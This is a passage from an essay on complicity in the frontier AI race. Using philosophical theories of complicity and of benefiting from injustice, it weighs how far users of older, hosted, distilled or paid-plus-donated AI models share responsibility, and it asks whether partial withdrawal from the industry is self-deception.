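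*Against Market Complicity* argues that trading with a company doesn't make anyone responsible for decisions they have no power to make, which would clear this firm entirely. The argument is a good reason not to blame the firm for everything Moonshot does. It is a weaker reply to Lepora and Goodin, who hold contributors responsible only for their own contribution.

A third person uses a free model whose developer distilled it from Claude. They pay Anthropic nothing and may help a rival that takes its customers, but they benefit from frontier work more directly than the other two. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* notes that any theory of benefiting has to decide what it means for a benefit to come "from" an injustice. Distillation is a difficult case because the model's abilities come partly from Claude but would be just as useful if Anthropic had developed Claude slowly and safely.

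Barry and Wiens's test implies, awkwardly, that someone who chose the model to avoid paying Anthropic might owe Anthropic something. If the developer wronged anyone by distilling Claude without permission, it wronged Anthropic. Under Barry and Wiens's theory, victims can trace value into other people's hands. If Bill stole John's car, kept it and gave Susan his old one, John could trace the value to Susan. The theory also covers violations of rights that leave the victim no worse off. Driver's objection about character is more troubling, because a person who looks forward to each new Claude for the free copies that will follow wants the race to continue, even if they never pay for it.

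The last case is someone who pays a frontier lab and gives the same amount to safety work, as Ladish proposed in 2023. Per dollar spent, they contribute more to the lab than any of the others do. Reagle's formula has no term for good done elsewhere, so the donation doesn't make them less complicit. But the subscription and donation together may leave the public safer, if $20 of safety work lowers the risk by more than a $20 subscription raises it. Driver accepts that a complicit act can be right when it is the best option available. Subscribing would be the best option here only if it helps the person do or earn more, because otherwise they could donate without subscribing.

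The website of the podcast The Animal Turn compares donations that offset meat-eating to indulgences, the payments medieval Christians made to reduce their punishment for sins. The comparison is fair to people who donate to stop thinking about the problem, but less fair when the money reduces the same danger that the subscription adds to, since an indulgence didn't have to help the person the sinner had wronged. Lawford-Smith also allows that people who put all their effort into one cause may have an excuse for neglecting another. A safety researcher who relies on Claude has a better excuse, because the work and the harm concern the same cause.

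| User | Contribution to the race | What they owe for benefiting | What others may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads an old model and tells nobody | Almost none | Nothing, or a small sum on Pasternak's view | Nothing |
| Pays an independent host | Small, but larger if the developer gets a share | The same | That they wanted to save money |
| Uses a free model distilled from a frontier model | Almost none | Possibly something to the frontier lab | That frontier models are worth copying |
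| Pays a frontier lab and donates | The whole fee | The donation may cover it | That they accept the lab's product but worry about the risk |

The theories disagree most about the private downloader and the donor. The downloader contributes far less, but the donor may do more to oppose the race, and does so publicly. Someone who mainly cares about harm should compare the size of the payment with what the donation achieves, while someone who cares about honouring the good may not want to pay the lab even if the donation achieves a lot.

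### Is partial withdrawal self-deception?

Critics can say that all four people are fooling themselves, because each still supports the industry somehow. *Against Vibes Part 2*, by William Bowman, an academic in Canada, shows how this can happen. Bowman has no qualms about running models locally and has spent only $10 on AI services, for experiments. He also uses some professional models free through his job, and counts it as a small bonus that this costs the industry money. After publishing the essay, he added that usage data might help the companies attract investment, an argument he found "pretty compelling". He also accepted that a fully ethical user may exist only in theory.

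The charge is fair when a choice makes people feel better but changes nothing. A Claude subscriber who switches to an older model still pays $20 a month, and a law firm that buys a specialized product may be paying Anthropic through the seller. But the charge doesn't fit a firm that moves its work from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 and so pays Anthropic 99% less. That firm would be deceiving itself if it claimed to have left the race entirely, since it still pays Anthropic 1% of what it did before.

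Lepora and Goodin's theory holds that complicity comes in degrees and that a smaller contribution deserves less blame, which supports the firm. Lawford-Smith adds that avoiding complicity completely may be impossible or too demanding when supply chains are hard to see and there are few clean alternatives. People would then have no duty to avoid it completely. This would apply to a buyer who can't find a computer without parts from one of Anthropic's shareholders.

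Trying to remove every link to the labs can also become a distraction. Milburn and Fischer mention that strict vegans may have their own vice, "a self-indulgent obsession with moral purity". A person who spends a month looking for a graphics card with no link to a lab could probably do more good by working on AI policy instead. Lawford-Smith thinks that people who can't avoid complicity still have duties because of it, and should look for ways to reduce the injustice itself. A buyer who has cut their payments to the labs by 99% may therefore still have a duty, but a campaign or a donation would be a better way to meet it than trying to cut the last 1%.
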